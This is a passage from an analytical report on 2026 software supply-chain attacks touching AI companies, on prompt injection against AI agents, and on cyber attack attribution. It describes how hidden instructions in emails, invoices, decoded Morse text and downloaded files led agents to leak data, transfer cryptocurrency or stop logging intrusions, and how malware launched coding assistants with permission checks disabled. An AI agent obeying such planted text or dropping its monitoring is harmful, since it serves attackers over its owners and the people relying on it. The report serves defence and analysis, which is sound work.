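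OpenAI was one of the companies affected. SecurityWeek reports that the automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version. That process had access to the certificate used to show customers that ChatGPT and other apps really come from OpenAI. A thief with the certificate might have been able to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine.

OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software. It replaced its signing certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it also disclosed an embarrassing weakness in its signing process.

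### Mini Shai-Hulud

TeamPCP attacked again on 11 May with a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages. The victims included TanStack, which makes tools for web developers; the French AI company Mistral AI; and Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks the inputs and outputs of language models.

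TanStack used trusted publishing, in which the registry gives a project's build system a short-lived token, so the attackers had no permanent publishing password to steal. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes how they stole a token instead. They put malicious code in their own copy of the project, and an automated process with too many privileges ran it. That code left altered files in a cache that the build system reuses to save time. When TanStack's release process later loaded those files, the attackers' code took the new token from the computer's memory and used it to publish infected packages.

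The worm also reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI says the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source-code repositories that the two employees could open, but no other information or code. The repositories contained certificates for signing iPhone, Mac and Windows apps, so the company had to replace its certificates for the second time in two months.

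OpenAI had started adding stricter controls after the Axios attack, including a minimum age for new packages. SecurityWeek reports that the two computers had not yet received the new settings, which would have prevented the malicious downloads. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the company found no unexpected signing with the old certificates and no unauthorised changes to its published software.

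Mistral AI confirmed that attackers had released malicious versions of its packages and that the attack had affected one developer's computer. The company found no evidence that they had broken into its infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages* quotes Microsoft's finding that the malicious code in the Python package ran as soon as a program imported it. TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 GB of Mistral's internal source code and offered it for $25,000. If the claim is true, a buyer could study how Mistral's products work, but having the code would not change a model's answers.

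On computers in Israel or Iran, the worm also had a one-in-six chance of playing audio at full volume and then deleting every file it could reach. TeamPCP has since made the worm available to others and offered $1,000 in a contest for compromising packages with it. A China-linked espionage group has also used Shai-Hulud to collect credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

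### What a valid signature proves

TanStack's infected packages carried valid signatures that met a demanding standard, SLSA Build Level 3. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity described the worm that infected them as the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with such signatures.

The signature covers a statement about how a package was made. The build service computes a short fingerprint, h(p), of the finished package p and signs a record that contains

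h(p), the source repository, the build process

Anyone who downloads the package can recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. If an attacker replaces p with a malicious package p* after the build, the fingerprints don't match and the check fails. But if the attacker inserts code into the build itself, the service computes h(p*) and signs that instead. The check then passes even though p* is malicious, because the signature only shows that the package came from that build process.

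The signatures on TanStack's packages could show only that nobody had changed the packages after the build. Vanderlee and Carrera therefore go too far when they describe this kind of evidence as proof that "the code has not been tampered with".

Build signatures are still useful against simpler thefts. TeamPCP published the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI. If all genuine releases had carried build signatures, users who required a signature could have rejected those versions. Missing build information also helped expose a September attack on the AI memory system MemOS. The attacker's npm releases lacked the usual link to the source code, which suggested they hadn't come from the project's normal build system.

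After the March attack, Telnyx switched to trusted publishing, which Akamai says greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised releases. This is probably true of releases made with stolen passwords, but TanStack was already using trusted publishing when attackers hijacked its release process six weeks later.

AI coding agents may make misplaced trust in signatures more dangerous. According to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, Google found that packages published with stolen build tokens can pass the automated trust checks that coding agents use. Agents can also choose bad packages when no signature is involved. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a case in which a coding agent helped add a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Korean hackers, to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project.

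The certificates that OpenAI replaced identify the company behind an app, regardless of how the app was built, so they are reliable only while nobody else can use the company's signing key.

### Code that sits next to the model

Some of the compromised packages worked closely enough with a model that an attacker might have used them to change its answers. One was xinference, which companies use to run models and send their answers to other programs. Expel's *More supply chain compromises* reports that attackers added code to it to collect credentials.

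MemOS stores information for an AI agent and retrieves it when a user asks a question. In September 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of MemOS's OpenClaw plugin and Python package. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malware in the plugin ran every time the agent recalled a memory, and that the plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker.

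From that position, an attacker could in principle have altered the memories before the model read them. A false memory might, for example, lead a bank's assistant to treat a suspicious company as already cleared by an analyst. But SC Media reports only the theft of prompts and credentials, not altered memories or answers.

Tensorlake's product runs AI agents and AI-written code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that keep them from damaging other systems. On 8 October 2026, researchers found malware in its npm package. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malicious version as 0.5.144. The malware ran during installation, on the developer's own computer or build system, so the sandbox offered no protection.

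According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), researchers detected the malicious release about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, about 13 copies would have been downloaded by then. For those few users, however, the malware could be very harmful, because in some circumstances cancelling a stolen GitHub token could trigger code designed to erase the victim's home folder.

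### What the attackers changed

The table compares the four main package attacks of 2026.

| Attack | Time until detection or removal | Reach | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Same day | Two malicious versions of a widely used package | Exposed keys; extortion groups profited from the wider campaign |
| Axios, March | Under three hours | Customers in at least 13 countries needed help | Infected computers; OpenAI replaced a certificate |
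| Mini Shai-Hulud, May | Varied by package | More than 170 packages | Stolen credentials, including some from OpenAI |
| Tensorlake, October | Detected in about 11 minutes | Roughly 13 downloads before detection at the usual rate | Malware designed to steal credentials |

All four attacks involved malicious code, but the accounts of them don't describe any change to a model's parameters or answers. The affected software is used by AI companies and their customers, but only some of it was built for AI. It is reasonable to call the LiteLLM and MemOS incidents attacks on AI, but Axios is a general web tool that AI companies also use.

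Google Threat Intelligence Group considers leading models highly resilient to direct compromise and the software around them more vulnerable. Google sells such models, so it isn't neutral, but the 2026 cases fit its view. Those cases are weaker evidence about unnoticed attacks, because a stolen key may show up in a bill or a login record, while a few wrong answers from a compromised model can look like ordinary mistakes.

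Altering a bank's fraud scores this way would be simple in principle. Suppose an intruder can change the library that passes on the detector's score. He adds a rule that gives every payment to his account a score of 0.1, well below the bank's cut-off of 0.6 for sending payments to an analyst. He doesn't need to poison the training data or build a surrogate model. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because it may already be giving the right score before the library replaces it. The bank could find the change by scoring the same payments on a clean copy of the software and comparing the results.

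Criminals probably have better options most of the time. The same key-stealing program works on thousands of victims, while producing a false fraud score requires detailed knowledge of one bank's system. The intruder would also need to stay hidden long enough to move the money, and defenders often find malicious packages within hours.

But a large enough prize can justify a tailored attack. Vanderlee and Carrera describe one in which North Korean hackers reportedly tricked their way into a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency software company. They then altered the company's software so that it changed one customer's transactions, and stole an estimated $1.4 billion. The altered software did not involve an AI model, as far as their account shows, but the attack demonstrates that attackers can use a supplier's code to change financial decisions as well as to steal passwords.

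### What stolen keys and models are worth

Stolen credentials for AI tools have become valuable in their own right. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, covers TeamPCP's continuing campaign. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the findings, TeamPCP collects these credentials and sells them to other criminals.

A buyer can use the keys to run models at the victim's expense without altering any model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in some cases Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and that the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. In one case, attackers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours.

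Some attackers steal the models themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a group stole drug research and a healthcare organisation's own model, then threatened to publish both. A stolen fraud detector could be more useful for committing fraud than for blackmail, because the thief would know the model as well as the white-box attacker in the Milan experiments did.

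### Waiting before installing

The simplest defence is to wait before installing new packages. Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies to wait at least 24 hours after a new npm release. That delay would have kept out the malicious Axios versions, and OpenAI's experience in May suggests that such a rule would have worked there too. Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates, now waits three days by default. The delay works only if someone else finds the malware first, but researchers and security companies examine new releases without waiting for ordinary users to install them.

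Since July 2026, new versions of npm's software have also blocked installation scripts unless the user approves them. This removes the easiest way to run malware during installation, which the Tensorlake attack relied on. It would not stop code that runs after installation, such as the malware in Mistral AI's Python package or the MemOS plugin.

Companies can limit the damage by giving each build only the keys it needs and erasing the build machine after every job. They can also refuse to give code proposed by strangers access to secrets when it runs, which would have blocked the route into Trivy and TanStack. After an attack, they have to replace every key the malware could have reached. Trivy's developers did so after an earlier intrusion, but the attacker may have kept enough access to obtain the new keys, according to iTnews.

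Delaying updates is risky because many of them fix security flaws. Google found a server on which AI agents compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. A bank that delays a patch by a day is exposed to such attacks for that day. It could install urgent fixes early, but someone would have to check them, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

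## Hidden instructions to AI assistants and agents

An attacker who can't alter the software around a language model may still be able to control the model by putting instructions in text it will read. This is called prompt injection. It differs from planting false articles for chatbots, which supplies false information rather than instructions.

### One stream of text

A language model takes a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next. When a bank employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software joins three pieces together:

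input = developer's rules + user's request + email

Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* attributes the problem to combining trusted and untrusted text. Developers can mark where each piece begins and train the model to obey only the trusted text. But the model learns this from examples, much as a fraud detector learns to recognize fraud, so it may still follow instructions hidden in an unusual email.

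Databases had a similar weakness, as Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome points out in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models don't separate commands from other text as strictly.

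Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because users often want it to follow those instructions. An invoice, for example, is a request to pay a certain amount into a certain account, and coding agents read files of project instructions that they are meant to follow.

Attackers can hide their text from the user by making it white on a white background. Zeng and colleagues also list using characters that take up no space on the screen.

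### An invoice agent at a bank

Suppose a bank's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the bank's records, checks the amount against the order and pays. It can also update the records and email suppliers.

A criminal sends a bank an invoice for a small, plausible amount. The invoice contains hidden text, written to look like a note from the accounts department, that instructs the bank's AI agent to replace a large supplier's account number with the criminal's. If the agent obeys, no money moves until the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives. That invoice matches the order, so the agent pays it into the criminal's account. The bank may not discover the fraud until the supplier asks about the missing payment.

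Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which together allow data theft. More generally, an agent is vulnerable when it reads untrusted content, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. The invoice agent meets all three conditions. If it read only text written by the bank's own staff, the criminal's invoice would never reach it. If it could read the supplier records but couldn't change them, make payments or send anything outside the bank, the worst result would be a misleading note to a colleague.

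The agent might also accept a forged invoice with a false account number, but that is ordinary invoice fraud, which works on human clerks too. An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore the hidden note but could still accept the forged invoice.

### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files, met all three conditions for data theft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how a single crafted email could make Copilot leak data to an outsider without the employee clicking on anything. The email had to get past a Microsoft classifier for injected prompts and a safeguard that removed links. In the usual form of this attack, the model writes private data into the web address of a link to the attacker's server, which receives the data when the link is opened.

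Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because no crime is known to have used it. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in the sense that it affected a real product. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but is also well placed to check.

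Coding agents have similar flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responds to demonstrations in which a malicious file made two of Amazon's coding tools run commands without asking the user, sometimes with the help of invisible characters. These attacks were less practical than EchoLeak because the user had to have a chat open and deliberately access the file. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, and an agent's stored memory.

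### Two thefts from Bankr wallets

The clearest documented theft by prompt injection happened in May 2026 and involved two AI systems, Bankrbot and Grok. Bankrbot trades cryptocurrency for users who give it instructions in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and the account of Grok, X's chatbot, had one.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft. The thief posted a message in Morse code, which Grok reportedly decoded in a public reply. The decoded text was a request for Bankrbot to send tokens from Grok's wallet, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The thief's post has since disappeared, so the account of the Morse code relies on other people's descriptions of it. But the transfer is visible on a public blockchain, and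 Bankr's developer acknowledged the weakness that allowed it. He said 80 per cent of the money had come back, which would leave about $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding.

Grok only decoded a message, as its user asked. The decisive error came when Bankrbot treated the decoded text as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent.

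The cause of a second theft is much less certain. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more and again attributes it to encoded messages passed through Grok. Its source is a post by Yu Xian of the security company SlowMist, which quoted an explanation from Bankrbot. A chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence, since it may repeat what people wrote about the earlier theft.

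Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) raises the possibility that the attacker had instead obtained the wallets' private keys. One victim saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr also told victims to set up new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This advice makes more sense if the keys were stolen than if the bot was tricked, though it may have been a precaution. Although the second theft is well documented, it remains unclear how the attacker carried it out.

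### Attempts on other agents

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. The sites are good evidence that criminals are trying this, but not that any agent paid.

Another security company, Forever Security, says it found a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company couldn't determine how the file got there, but suspected that a compromised website had made the browser save it.

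Clubic also reports an anecdote from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point. A company was reportedly using an AI agent to check web requests for signs of intrusion. Attackers hid a message in the technical details of their requests telling the agent to stop recording their activity for ten minutes, and it did. If confirmed, this would be a serious case, because the attackers would have used the company's own defence to hide their activity. But Merveille doesn't name the company, and his employer sells protection against attacks.

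### AIXBT and the stolen control panel

AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the thief allegedly broke into the agent's dashboard at 2 a.m. and queued two prompts telling it to transfer the ether.

If that is what happened, the orders came through the model's ordinary control panel, and nobody deceived the model about who was giving them. A thief with a stolen password can make transfers through someone's online bank in much the same way. The headline of The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) attributes the loss to dashboard access, but the summary also cites the account's maintainer as saying that the attacker reached the wallet through "malicious prompting". Both can be true if the dashboard accepted orders as prompts.

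A well-designed agent should arguably question a large transfer to a stranger in the middle of the night, as a careful bank clerk would, but that would be a general check against theft. An agent that could perfectly tell its owner's instructions from everything else would have ignored the EchoLeak email and the text that Grok decoded, but it would still have obeyed the AIXBT thief, because he was using the owner's channel.

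### Assistants started by malware

Two attacks on software developers also fail this test. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The code was meant to start the Amazon Q assistant and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) calls this a prompt injection and notes that users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, a figure that covers every version, not just the malicious one. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error kept the code from running, so this was a failed attempt at sabotage through code compromise.

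Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that attackers stole the publishing token for Nx, a tool developers use to build software, in August 2025 and distributed malicious versions for four hours. The malware searched victims' computers for keys and passwords. It also looked for AI coding assistants, started them with their permission checks switched off and prompted them to list files that might be worth stealing. The assistants had no way to detect that malware, not the user, had started them.

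The assistants were not much help to the thieves. GitGuardian (2025), which searches public code for leaked passwords, found that they wrote the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems (26 per cent) where the malware had targeted them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports a success rate of under a quarter. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and in many other cases the assistants searched only Nx's own folder. One version of the malware was presented as an authorised security test, which led to refusals, although a similar story had worked for the operators of GTG-1002.

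In Wiz's sample, the files the assistants found contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better to write the search code in advance. Wiz suspects that they used AI for the novelty.

### How the cases are counted

The table applies the same test to all six incidents.

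| Incident | How the instructions reached the model | Prompt injection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot read | Yes | Demonstration; no known victims |
| Bankr, 4 May 2026 | A public reply by Grok | Yes | $155,000 to $200,000 taken, 80 per cent reportedly returned |
| Bankr, 19 May 2026 | Disputed | Unknown | At least $170,000 taken |
| AIXBT | The agent's own dashboard | No | About $100,000 taken |
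| Amazon Q extension | Malicious code in an official release | No | The code failed to run |
| Nx | Malware that started the assistants | No | Over 2,000 secrets leaked, few of them through AI |

All the thefts blamed on malicious prompts (AIXBT and the two Bankr cases) total roughly $425,000 to $470,000. Only the first Bankr theft has good evidence of prompt injection, and most of that money was reportedly returned.

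Readers of public databases can easily make this mistake. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) attributes the AIXBT transfer to "malicious prompts", and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes the first Bankr theft in similar terms. Both incidents belong in the OECD's database, which covers harm involving AI, but a reader who used these entries to count deceived models would count one too many.

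Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that the vendor Ox Security studied 542,207 software components and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26 per cent of the agent skills and 22 per cent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. In tool poisoning, a tool's description misleads the agent. MCP servers connect agents to outside tools. These figures can mislead because they are shares of the flagged components, not of all components, and because a malicious skill may have no users.

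Infosecurity Magazine reports that malware from the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, hides files in coding assistants' folders to avoid detection. The presence of these files doesn't by itself show that any assistant followed an instruction in them.

### How often injection works

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting. The 14 per cent rate for prompt injection in Wang and Saxena's tests, for instance, applies to one trading agent built on an older model. A criminal can also usually try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten at that rate would give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. With a much better model that followed only 1 per cent of injected instructions, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent for ten attempts, but it would be 63 per cent for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores a message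 once will probably ignore an identical one, so an attacker would change the wording. Tests that use a fixed list of attacks don't allow for this, which is a good reason to let the attack adapt, as *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does with 14 models.

A criminal also loses almost nothing by sending another invoice. A thief who tests a bank's fraud detector may lose a stolen card each time, but if an AI assistant ignores an instruction hidden in an invoice, the attempt may go unnoticed.

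Asking a person to approve each action sounds like an obvious safeguard, but people get used to clicking "yes". Willison discusses a test in which 1,053 paid testers used an AI agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, the testers saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. The agent's automatic checks would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. If people and software made independent mistakes, using both would let through

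0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent, hardly better than the 11 per cent for the software alone.

The agent's own maker published these results, and paid testers may have been less careful than people working on their own computers. The test also measured how well people and software recognise a dangerous command, not how often hidden text produces one. A new account number for a supplier looks much more innocent than a command to delete files, so the automatic checks might do worse at a bank.

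### Limiting what an agent may do

Since no filter catches everything, it is safer to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to limit the damage it can do. CryptoSlate recommends enforcing those limits in ordinary code outside the model, where text given to the model cannot override them. The table applies this approach to the invoice agent.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the bank gives up |
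|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts payments and a person approves them | Automatic payment to a criminal | Most of the time saved |
| It pays only accounts that staff have verified | Payment to a new account | Speed when a supplier is new or changes banks |
| It can pay only a fixed total per day | Unlimited losses | Automatic payment of large invoices |
| It can't send emails or open links | Leaks of supplier records by those routes | Automatic questions to suppliers |
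| It receives only the amount, date and invoice number | Instructions in free text | The ability to handle unusual requests |

The second limit probably gives the most protection for the staff time it takes. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 invoices each month involve a new or changed account, and an employee needs five minutes to call each supplier. The checks take a little over three hours a month, compared with 83 hours if someone spends five minutes on every invoice. The employee has to use a phone number already on file, because the number on the invoice could be false. The agent must have no access to the list of verified accounts, because the hidden instructions could otherwise make it change the list.

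This limit wouldn't stop the agent from paying a real supplier twice, or from overpaying a supplier who had planted the instructions. A daily cap would limit those losses.

Bankr already offered several such controls, including a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients. If Grok's wallet had been restricted to a list that excluded the thief's address, the May transfer would have been blocked even after Bankrbot accepted the order. But Bankrbot appeals to users because it can send money to anyone in response to a short post, and every control makes that less convenient.

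A bank has less control when the agent belongs to a customer. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) describes agents that entered accounts at major US banks, generally after customers had given them login details. Some appeared to do more than their users had asked, but they may have simply misunderstood, so this isn't evidence of an attack. Still, an agent with the customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, and it may also read the customer's email. A bank could offer agents a separate login that can view the balance but not make payments, though customers who want their agent to pay bills would have little reason to use it.

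## What it means to attribute an attack to a state

Attribution means assigning responsibility for an attack to a machine, a person, a group or a state. Investigators can often identify only some of these. If hidden text in an invoice makes a bank's AI agent pay a criminal, the bank can see which account received the money but not who wrote the text. Journalists may blame North Korea for an attack because of a familiar piece of code, but a court would want to know who used the code and on whose orders.

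### The machine, the person and the party responsible

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen, has broken into her computer from Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that some activity at the San Francisco site was causing him problems, but they did not discuss hacking.

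An investigator can attribute an attack to a machine (Karen's or George's), the person who pressed the keys (George), or the party ultimately responsible. Lin argues that the right answer depends on how it will be used. The Defense Department can block Karen's computer without knowing that George exists, but a prosecutor has to identify George. A government that wants to punish Russia has to connect the attack to the Russian state, and a complaint over dinner is weak evidence of that connection.

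Finding the machines is mostly technical work. Logs on the attacked computer contain the internet address of Karen's machine, and investigators may be able to subpoena her name from her internet provider. They can fail to identify her if the provider has deleted its records or if many customers share one address. If they do identify her, they examine her computer and may find a program that regularly contacts a machine in Greece. They then need help from the Greek authorities, or they have to break into that machine themselves. Even if it is registered to George, somebody else may have been using it.

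### Findings, accusations and verdicts

Technical attribution usually ends with a threat cluster, a set of intrusions that share tools, servers or methods. An analyst who assigns an attack to a cluster believes the same people probably carried out the attack and the earlier intrusions, but may not know who they are. Security companies form clusters from their own data and choose their own names for them, so one group can have half a dozen names.

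Political attribution happens when a government publicly blames a state for an attack. A government may choose not to do this, even when it has identified the state responsible, to protect a source or avoid a quarrel. Governments may also have evidence that companies lack, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants. Lin cites reports that the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly on evidence from monitoring equipment it already had in place. Outsiders can rarely check this kind of evidence.

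To convict someone, prosecutors have to prove what that person did, with evidence the defence can challenge. An indictment is only an accusation. International law has a separate test for states. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private group's acts count as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for every act of Nicaragua's contra rebels, although it had financed, trained and armed them. To hold the United States responsible for the rebels' acts, the court required that it had effective control over the particular operations involved.

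Attackers also make claims about who carried out an attack. A claim may help investigators if it includes something only the intruder could know, but a group can just as easily take credit for someone else's attack or use a false name.

### From toleration to a direct order

A government can tolerate hackers, encourage them, pay for their tools, found their group, choose their targets or use its own officers. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (December 2025), an advisory written with other US agencies and foreign partners, describes several groups with different degrees of government involvement. These groups flood websites with traffic to make them unavailable, or get into poorly protected control panels at sites such as water plants and farms.

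| Group | Connection to the Russian state | How firmly the agencies put it |
|---|---|---|
| Most pro-Russian hacktivist groups | Shared aims but no direct government ties | As a general description |
| Sector16 | Indirect support in exchange for particular operations | "May have" |
| Z-Pentest | Members came from CARR and NoName057(16), but the group is separate from the military intelligence service, the GRU | An assessment, without "likely" |
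| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) | GRU unit 74455 supported its creation, and people suspected of belonging to the unit paid for its tools for flooding websites | "Likely" |
| NoName057(16) | A centre set up on the Kremlin's behalf created the group; the centre's staff developed its attack tool, paid for its network and chose targets | An assessment, without "likely" |

The US government was less cautious about CARR elsewhere. Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* describes indictments and sanctions announced alongside the advisory, and quotes the US claim that the GRU "founded, funded and directed" the group. The difference could matter in law, because paying for CARR's tools would probably not make Russia responsible for its attacks, but directing a particular attack would. The GRU's role also doesn't show that an officer picked every target, including the two American dairy farms that CARR claimed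 to have broken into in November 2023. For NoName057(16), the legal question is partly whether the centre whose staff ran the group is part of the state.

US prosecutors charged a woman named Dubranova with supporting both groups, and she pleaded not guilty in both cases, according to Paubox's *Pro-Russia hacktivists target infrastructure in global cyber attacks*. A conviction would establish her actions without necessarily showing who gave the orders.

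An old attribution may not apply to a new attack, even one by the same people. CISA and its partners believe that CARR's administrators had become unhappy with the GRU's support and funding by September 2024. Those administrators then founded Z-Pentest with an administrator from NoName057(16) and kept using CARR's methods. An investigator could correctly recognise the people and methods behind a Z-Pentest attack and still be wrong to blame the GRU.

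The groups' announcements are unreliable. CISA and its partners say that the groups regularly exaggerate the effects of their attacks and sometimes invent them. Z-Pentest and Sector16 jointly claimed one intrusion, which is evidence that they cooperate but doesn't show which group did what.

### How the Axios evidence fits together

The March 2026 attack on Axios, a widely used web package, spread malware and shows how investigators use files to link an attack to a country. Google's report *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

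Larsen and colleagues' main evidence is the malware, an updated version of WAVESHAPER, a program they had already connected with UNC1069. The new version accepts more commands and formats its messages differently, but both versions check for instructions in the same way, put files in the same temporary folders and identify themselves to the server with the same unusual browser label. Larsen and colleagues also found connections to the attackers' server from a VPN node that UNC1069 had used before, and a link between nearby servers and the group's earlier operations. They don't give a confidence level for the attribution.

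CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA Likely Compromises Axios npm Package* attributes the attack to Stardust Chollima, a North Korean group, with moderate confidence. The company calls the malware ZshBucket and says only Stardust Chollima uses it. The Mac version reused much old code, including function names. The server evidence was less clear, because the attackers' server had the same technical fingerprint as two others. Stardust Chollima had used one, but Famous Chollima, another North Korean group, had used the second to control its malware in May 2025. Larsen and colleagues list the second server's address as suspected UNC1069 infrastructure, so two companies linked the same server to different groups.

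Investigators can combine such evidence by asking how likely it would be under each explanation. For two suspects, A and B:

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

Suppose suspects A and B start out equally likely, and investigators find malware that is nine times as likely to appear in an attack by A as in one by B. The odds that A did it are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. A server that A has used before might triple those odds, but a server that B has used might bring them back down to 9 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why CrowdStrike didn't claim high confidence.

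Analysts can be more certain which country was behind an attack than which group carried it out. If they give group A a 75 per cent chance of being responsible, group B 20 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent, and both A and B are North Korean, they are 75 per cent sure of the group but 95 per cent sure of the country.

Amazon's cloud business reached a similar conclusion with medium confidence. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* names the group that CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima. Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios and Other npm Supply Chain* dates the announcement to 29 July. That confidence level covers the Axios attack and three earlier package attacks, which Amazon linked through booby-trapped packages, scripts that run during installation and reused code. Ordinary criminals also use booby-trapped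 packages and installation scripts, so the reused code is probably the strongest of this evidence.

US intelligence agencies use terms like "moderate confidence" to grade the quality of their evidence, separately from the likelihood of a conclusion. Neither CrowdStrike nor AWS converts its confidence level into a percentage, so readers can't tell whether "moderate" and "medium" mean the same thing.

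Agreement between companies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they examined the same malware and server. Counting the malware twice in the example would raise the odds from 9:1 to 81:1 without any new evidence. A company adds more when it has its own evidence, such as Google's record of the VPN node.

This evidence connects the Axios attack to earlier attacks, but the link from those attacks to the North Korean state comes from older investigations. Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* links the attack to a group it calls Nickel Gladstone, which it describes as state-sponsored and focused on earning money for the regime. State sponsorship would be a much closer relationship than toleration, but it wouldn't show whether an official ordered the attack on Axios or simply expected the group to bring in money.

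### Two Russian suspects in Poland

In the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, investigators disagreed about the group and the agency behind it.

| Investigator | Group | Stated confidence | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
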